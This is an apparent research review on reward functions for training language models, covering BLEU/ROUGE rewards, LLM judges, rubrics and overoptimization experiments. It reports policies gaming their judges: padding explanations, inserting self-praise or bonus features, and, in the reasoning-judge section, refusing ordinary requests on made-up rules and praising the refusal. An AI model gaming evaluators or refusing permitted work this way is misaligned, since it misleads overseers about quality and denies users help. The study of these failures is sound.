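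Part of the reason is that a fixed set of answers may not contain the errors the policy learns to produce. Extra verifier accuracy also does not help on problems where the policy's responses are all right or all wrong.

The mismatch can appear even in the simple step of finding the answer in a response. In a small experiment in 2026, a program that took the last number in the text identified a model's final answer more faithfully than one that looked for the reference anywhere in the response or one that read only the text between answer tags. The ranking changed when the programs were used as rewards to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school word problems. The model trained with the last-number rule got 32% of the test problems right, against 46% and 48% for the other two and 46% before training. The evidence is thin, with one run per reward and 50 test problems. When the models sampled their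 answers instead of always choosing the most likely word, the last-number rule came second and the answer tags came last.

A judge's accuracy still helps somewhat in predicting whether training with it will improve a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Those thresholds don't transfer between settings, though, since the judge in *RLLM* with 70% accuracy raised its policy's score by more than six points.

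## Training on open-ended instructions: BLEU and ROUGE against learned rewards

Chang and colleagues' results with BLEUBERI, their method of training on BLEU, are the strongest evidence that overlap with a reference can be a useful reward, even for a general-purpose assistant. Overlap metrics seemed especially unsuited to this use because a request for four headlines or a travel plan, unlike most mathematics problems, has countless good answers. Training on ROUGE had also made news summaries unreadable.

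### How often BLEU agrees with chat users

They started with an agreement study on 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. The Arena data contains no references, so the team had several language models write them. They then checked how often the response with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen:

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
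| Length (the longer response wins) | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Learned reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

The larger reward model's figure is 75.6% in the paper's introduction but 77.6% in its results section, so BLEU trailed it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. By the results section's figures, BLEU with five references achieved 73% of the larger reward model's improvement over picking the longer response.

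BLEU can do this because good answers to the same request share facts and formatting as well as phrasing. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response matched the reference on word sequences that included the two language headings and the figure 6.1, so both its format and its factual content raised its BLEU score.

This test is somewhat easier than scoring responses during training, though, because the two responses in each Arena pair come from different models. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can take many forms. Its results came closest to the reward models' on writing and code.

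### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's BLEU was lowest. Although agreement had been highest with five references, the main runs used only the one that came with each prompt. People wrote 45% of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest.

They ran GRPO with eight responses per prompt, using either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. As controls, they trained on random numbers between 0 and 1, and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary word-level training on the references. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on four benchmarks of user requests. These are the average scores:

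| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Unlike the two Qwen models, the Llama model had already gone through one round of SFT on the full pool, because it could barely follow instructions without it.

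BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the 7B Qwen model and 61% on the 3B one, and a slightly larger gain than the reward model on Llama. Random rewards can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores, but here they had almost no effect on the 7B model and made the 3B model worse, so the gains from BLEU must come from the information in the score.

With the same number of update steps, SFT did better than GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. The references evidently contained much of what the models needed to learn. The experiment shows that BLEU is a workable reward, but it gives little reason to prefer GRPO with BLEU to SFT when references are available.

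The results of training with BLEU also depended on the choice of prompts. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained on those with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on a random selection and 33.4 on those with the highest, which is below its starting score. For the Qwen models, the choice of prompts mattered less when training with the reward model. One likely reason BLEU works better on low-scoring prompts is that untrained models sometimes fail completely. When asked for headlines about a new source of bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about counting fruit in baskets and included computer code and some Korean. Almost any metric that compares responses with a sensible reference would rank this one last. When the model already handles a prompt well, BLEU is used to rank good responses against each other, and differences in wording matter more.

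### Human ratings and factual accuracy

Two of the paper's authors compared how the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B responded to 120 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response. The team first removed stock openings that could have identified the models. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references began that way.

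One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response as good as or better than the other model's in 67.5% of the 120 pairs, and the second annotator did so in 52.5%. Across their 240 judgements, they preferred the other model's response 96 times. Both had a clear preference on only 63 pairs, so at least 57 judgements were ties and the BLEU-trained model won at most 87. A difference this small could be chance, and it fits the paper's conclusion that the models were about equally good. On the 63 pairs where both had a preference, the annotators' agreement was only fair (κ = 0.34).

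The BLEU-trained model did better on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, a tool that extracts factual claims from a response and checks each against search results. The table shows the share of claims that the search results supported, on three sets of questions:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.2% | 82.6% | 48.4% |
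| Reward model | 56.0% | 81.6% | 45.0% |
| BLEU | 63.9% | 84.9% | 49.4% |

VeriScore's overall score also depends on whether a response makes enough supported claims. By this measure, BLEU kept its lead on the second and third sets but roughly tied with the reward model on FreshQA (60.5 against 60.7).

The result is plausible, since the reward model had no reference to supply the facts. But VeriScore doesn't check whether a response answers the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. It gave the wrong birth date for her and no age. The response still got credit for true statements, such as that Tanaka had lived through the Second World War.

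### A small learned evaluator against ROUGE-L

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result with overlap metrics as rewards. The team trained PrefBERT, an evaluator with only 150 million parameters, on 19,000 responses rated for quality from 1 to 5. It reads a reference and a response, but not the prompt, and predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Like ROUGE, PrefBERT needs a reference, but it has learned from examples which differences matter.

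The team then used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 prompts from three datasets. One consists of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, another of instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and the third of passages from documents with instructions written to fit them. They compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model that uses no reference. GPT-4 rated responses to the full test set from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated responses to 150 of the prompts. These are the results for the 3B model:

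| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

By GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT was a far better reward than ROUGE-L, which made the model worse. The pattern was stronger for the 1.5B model, whose rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and rose to 3.74 with PrefBERT.

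The human ratings support PrefBERT less clearly. Its reported overall average of 3.36 is only 0.05 points above ROUGE-L's, a difference that could easily be chance. However, that average is inconsistent with PrefBERT's reported averages on the three datasets, which are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. If the dataset figures are correct and the datasets are weighted equally, PrefBERT averaged 3.55 and ROUGE-L 3.20, a lead of 0.35 points.

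Human raters scored the model trained with GRM below the one trained with ROUGE-L, though GPT-4 rated it highest of all the 3B models. By step 60 of training, its answers already reached the 1,024-token limit. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the paper by Liang, Li and colleagues, adds that the model did not follow any requested length, writing around 700 words when the prompt usually asked for fewer than 100. By human rating, the best and worst of the four rewards were therefore both learned, a difference that the LLM judge's ratings did not reflect.

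ROUGE-L's failure differed from those in the summarisation experiments of 2017 and 2019. The model's answers were generic and more repetitive, but not gibberish. Asked to categorise three AI technologies, it defined them instead. Its average reward rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, so it had hardly learned to increase ROUGE-L, let alone exploit it.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak. With GRPO, the problem may be better described as noise. Suppose the four responses to a prompt have ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, as large as if the scores had been far apart. If such small differences come from chance variation in wording, the policy gets full-sized updates that have little to do with quality.

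### A 2026 comparison and two other tests

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested BLEU again as one of several baselines for a reward of their own. They used GRPO on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references by GPT-4o mini, and averaged three runs. The table gives average scores on five open-ended benchmarks, most of them judged by GPT-4.1 mini:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
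|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT on the same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

BLEU again improved the two untuned Qwen models far more than random rewards did, reaching 74% and 78% of the reward model's gain. But it lowered the score of the Llama model, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and it did worse than SFT on all three models. Using random prompts may have put BLEU at a disadvantage, since BLEUBERI worked best on prompts selected for low BLEU. The reward model was also a newer version from the same series as BLEUBERI's.

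The last row is the new reward, which still relies on rules during training. Beforehand, a language model lists the key points that a response should cover and picks keywords for each from the reference. For each key point, the program extracts the sequence of keywords from the reference and from the response, including repetitions, and computes

content score = length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence

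The average over key points is half the reward. The other half comes from short programs, also written by the language model, that check features such as length and formatting.

The denominator matters because repeating keywords lengthens the response and lowers its reward. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the 3B model became extremely wordy and its score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The choice of keywords also helped, since picking them at random gave a score of 27.0.

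This reward beat the reward model on all three models, so string matching isn't necessarily worse than a learned reward. But a language model had already picked out the important parts of each reference, whereas BLEU doesn't separate important content from the rest. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the 3B model trained with BLEU wrote a fluent paragraph that incorrectly began with "No". The model trained with the reward model made the same mistake, while the SFT model answered correctly in one sentence.

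*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares the published BLEUBERI models with models trained from the same starting points using a reward model. On four chat and writing benchmarks, the models trained with a reward model scored about 12 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and at least 10 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because these models also planned each response before writing it, trained on different prompts, and could write up to 4,096 tokens in training instead of 512.

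*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared overlap metrics as rewards for training a speech model. Training on a metric gave the best result on that metric, usually at the expense of others, and training on BLEU gave the best average. All the scores measured overlap, so the comparison doesn't show which reward produced the best answers.

### Which explanations have evidence

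Something about the setup other than the choice of metric probably explains why overlap worked in one experiment and failed in another. Chang and colleagues got the same result (44.2) with BERTScore as with BLEU, using five references for each. But BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings in the PrefBERT experiment.

Reference quality is the most obvious candidate, and the agreement study tested it directly. With references by a very weak model, BLEU agreed with users less often than a rule that picks the longer response. The evidence from training is less clear. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources:

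| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References by a small Llama model were nearly as useful as Claude's. Across the five single-model sources, the correlation between agreement with users and the trained model's score was 0.34, which is weak evidence with only five points. Adding references raised agreement but didn't help in training. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that three references were barely better than one for their reward (31.1 against 30.7). When they replaced GPT-4o mini with an older Llama model as the source of references and keywords, the score fell to 28.9.

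Gemini's poor result probably has more to do with length than quality. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write no more than 512. BLEU's brevity penalty dominates the score when responses are much shorter than their references. Against a 900-word reference, the penalty factor is e^(1 − 900/200), or 0.030, for a 200-word response and 0.045 for a 220-word response. At the same n-gram precision, the second response scores 50% higher for being 10% longer. In the agreement study, BLEU also did worse when the references and responses differed more in length (r = −0.78). Length can't explain the failure of ROUGE-L in the PrefBERT experiment, where the references averaged 185 words and the responses 182.

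SFT offers a rough check on whether the references were better than what the model already wrote. The table brings together results from the three studies, with the longer SFT run for BLEUBERI:

| Experiment | Before training | SFT | Overlap reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 |
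| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 |

In the last row, imitating the references made the model much worse, so rewarding it for resembling them could not help much. Li and colleagues partly blame the SFT model's poor performance on casual and sometimes inaccurate Reddit answers. But poor references can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned Llama model improved with SFT and still got worse with BLEU.

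The starting model could explain the results in all four rows, since overlap rewards helped models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and harmed those that had. This would make sense if BLEU and ROUGE can distinguish a sensible response from a failed one but not a good response from a slightly better one. Nobody has tested this by training the untuned and tuned versions of one model on BLEU with the same prompts and references.

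Another possibility is that BLEU relies on judgements already made in writing the reference. A strong model that writes a reference chooses the facts, level of detail and format, and BLEU then measures how closely a response matches those choices. On this view, BLEU with a Claude reference is partly a model-based judge. The agreement study supports this, since BLEU did much better with references from stronger models. Combining BLEU with a reward model also gave higher agreement than either alone, which suggests that the reference added information. In training, however, the combination scored 43.9, no better than BLEU alone. The original dataset's references, many of them written by people, worked best, so a strong model's judgement isn't essential.

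GPT-4.1 mini, the judge on most of these benchmarks, may also favour the style of references written by other OpenAI models. The human comparison in the BLEUBERI paper is some evidence against this, but none of the studies tested it directly.

The effect of task type has been measured only for agreement, where BLEU was weak on mathematics. This suggests that BLEU would be a poor reward for mathematical answers, but the training prompts were mostly writing tasks, and no training run compared BLEU across prompt types.

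The BLEUBERI runs were also too short to tell whether a policy would eventually learn to match phrases in the reference at the expense of answer quality. The main runs took 1,250 steps. The 1,000-prompt run did slightly better than the 5,000-prompt run in a fifth as many steps, so the model may have learned what it could from BLEU in the first few hundred steps.

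## Controlled experiments: what happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge

A rising reward can hide falling quality, so controlled experiments use two scorers. Researchers train the policy on scores from a weak judge and measure quality with a stronger scorer, the gold standard, whose scores the policy never receives. They score the same responses with both throughout training, and the gap between the two curves shows how much of the reward comes from the weak judge's errors. In many of these experiments, the gold standard also labels the weak judge's training data.

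*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a compact version of this kind of experiment. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a gold judge from a different model family grade the policy's responses to prompts from outside the training distribution. The paper reports both scores, along with the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects. It treats the gold score as the best available estimate of true quality, not as ground truth.

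### The curves of 2022

Most of this work follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2022. Buying enough comparisons from people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N or PPO.

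They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N the divergence follows directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With the starting policy's gold reward set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to N = 60,000.

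A worked example with α = 1 shows the shape. The values of α and β are illustrative:

| N | KL | d | Gold reward, β = 0.3 | Gold reward, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.66 |

With β = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at about N = 43 and then falls by four-fifths. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the height and quadruples the KL divergence at which the decline begins. Larger reward models had smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and later, but the formula still predicts a decline for any β above zero.

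The small reward model's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. The researchers attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, which wastes part of the optimisation on noise. They attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as responses move away from those the reward model learned from.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as much new data gave a substantial improvement.

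The gold reward of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of the smaller policy, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model faster. It gained less because it started out better. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, although the researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

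### How much the amount of data matters

The OpenAI team found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality across responses and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and the data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.

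Because the rule depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding data helps slowly. Ignoring p and the constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter, and raises the useful KL budget from about 8 to 12.6. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so it leaves out any benefit from generalising from one response to similar ones. The close fit suggests that this omission matters less than one might expect.

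### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave responses to general user requests a score from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote an analysis first. They then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

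With judges that gave only a score, the results looked like those of 2022. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. This happened with training judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though larger ones generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the training judge rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the decline.

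Training against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept raising the gold score, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B got high scores from the gold judge by refusing ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, on the basis of a rule it had made up, and then praising its own refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target it didn't help.

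The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's, this policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, scoring 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3.

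Agreement on fixed responses, measured by Krippendorff's α, didn't predict which judges would produce a high gold score:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 8B reasoning judge, without the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B reasoning judge, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
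| 8B reasoning judge, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The last two judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written analyses. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential. Another possible explanation is that the judges also learned the gold judge's errors, so they tended to overrate the same responses it did. In that case, the rising gold score reflects how similar the judges were to the gold judge.

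Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses, the judge chooses one, and the update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other.

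Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had dropped to 501, while a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which had no training on the gold judge's verdicts, was at 542. Some early checkpoints of the reasoning judge also trained better policies than later, more accurate ones.

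The two studies may disagree partly because they used different gold standards. The gold judge that ranked reasoning judges higher was a reasoning model, while the one that ranked answer-only judges higher gave answers without reasoning. If judges tend to share errors with a gold judge of the same kind, each ranking could be partly an artefact of the gold judge used. Raychev and colleagues ran a limited follow-up with another learned judge, but it was inconclusive. They also trained their reasoning and answer-only judges by different methods, so the difference in results can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

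### Judges with rubrics

A rubric seems harder to exploit than an overall score, because it breaks quality into specific questions. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubric-based rewards. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The hidden standard was a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

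| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical questions credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected. But the error rate was much higher from the start among newly credited criteria, which come from the parts of a response that training is changing. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the average score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training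 ended, with a score of 0.316.

In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

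A stronger judge also did not fix a problem in the rubrics themselves. With the rubric, models on the panel preferred the medical policy trained against the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even when the judge applies such a rubric correctly, a policy can satisfy most of it by saying more, much as longer outputs can raise ROUGE recall.

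### When a policy finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the timing of such failures. They describe a judge as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A real judge has many overlapping biases, so the experiment added a known one. The reward was an ordinary rubric judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. A response with the feature could therefore outrank one without it whose rubric score was less than half a point higher.

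They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, each with four different features. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
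|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, features that correlated with good responses became dominant sooner, probably because training reinforced them together with the good content. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar dependence on what accompanies a trigger when they rewarded keywords in arithmetic. In the two runs without hacking, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for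 the other features, and the format spread more slowly after the policy discovered it.

Not all independent tests revealed the damage. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where another LLM does the judging, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the normally trained one 8.5, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have picked the worse model.

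### An exact gold standard

The gold standard in all these experiments is a model, so any flaw it shares with the training judge counts as quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its design can't capture differences between the labels and what people actually want. Wang and colleagues used the same Qwen model for the ordinary judge and the bonus judge, and treated the ordinary judge's biases as part of true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel members against medical and science experts and found about as much agreement as experts have with each other, but they used ordinary responses for that check. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b show that such a check may be unreliable after long training.

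*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a task with a computable answer. A model explains decisions made by access-control programs, which allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers can run a program on all of them and calculate exactly which features a decision depended on. The true score is the F1 between the features that the explanation cites and those that mattered, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

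They then damaged one part of the checker at a time and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version for 150 steps. The true score before this training was 0.731. Two numbers in a cell are separate runs:

| Checker used as the reward | Reward it gave at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
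| One access rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some related features treated as the same | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

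The reward is a poor guide to the true score. It reached 1.000 in one of the better runs and in three of the worst. It was low in both runs with a missing rule, although they did as well as training with the exact checker.

The checkers in the last two rows can't detect padding, because a set of features that is sufficient to explain a decision remains sufficient after the model adds irrelevant ones. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. It gets the full score for sufficiency, but its precision is 3/8 and its F1 is 0.55. The search agent trained on token recall padded its answers for the same reason, since recall doesn't penalize extra words.

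The checker that looked only at the decision failed for a different reason: every response already contained the right decision, so all rewards were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading did more harm than its 15% error rate suggests, because with ten features, a 15% error rate on each affects about 80% of responses. A missing rule changed the level of the scores but rarely their order, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the order.

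To predict these results, the researchers had first measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The decision-only checker did so 50.4% of the time, about what chance would give, and the sufficiency checker did so 20.8% of the time. Damage grew with this error rate, and the increase was 2.3 times as steep for checkers that scored explanations too high as for those that scored them too low.

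Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model family, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Training against the sufficiency checker lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven. The drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

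### What an aggregate F1 hides

The same team then tested the models on real access rules from public software. These are the average scores for three of them, with both runs of exact training in the F1 column:

| Model | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Trained on the exact checker | 0.754 | 0.740, 0.745 |
| Trained on the sufficiency checker | 0.702 | 0.779 |

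The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest F1. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965, and the extra citations lowered precision only slightly because a large share of the features mattered under these rules. In the earlier example, where only three of the eight cited features determined the decision, the same habit lowered F1 sharply. The differences in F1 here are within the margin of error, so the padded explanations aren't reliably better even by that measure. Precision and recall, viewed together, show that the model hardly selects among the features, which F1 alone does not reveal.

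This version of F1 is a more favourable test of the metric than token F1, because it compares causes rather than words and the reference is exactly right. It still can't distinguish a careful explanation that omits something from an indiscriminate one.

### How judges and fixed metrics fail differently

The formula of a fixed metric often makes it possible to predict how a policy will exploit it, such as by padding answers when the reward is recall, and a reader can spot the exploit in a few outputs. Judge failures are harder to predict, but some are obvious once they occur, such as a model refusing to write an essay or the gibberish that fooled the fine-tuned mathematics verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept responses with no content, and that policies have collapsed onto such responses during training. The greater danger is that another judge, or a benchmark that uses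 one, may also score the failure highly. Human readers can miss rubric errors too, since a medical answer that omits one of two required conditions may look sensible.
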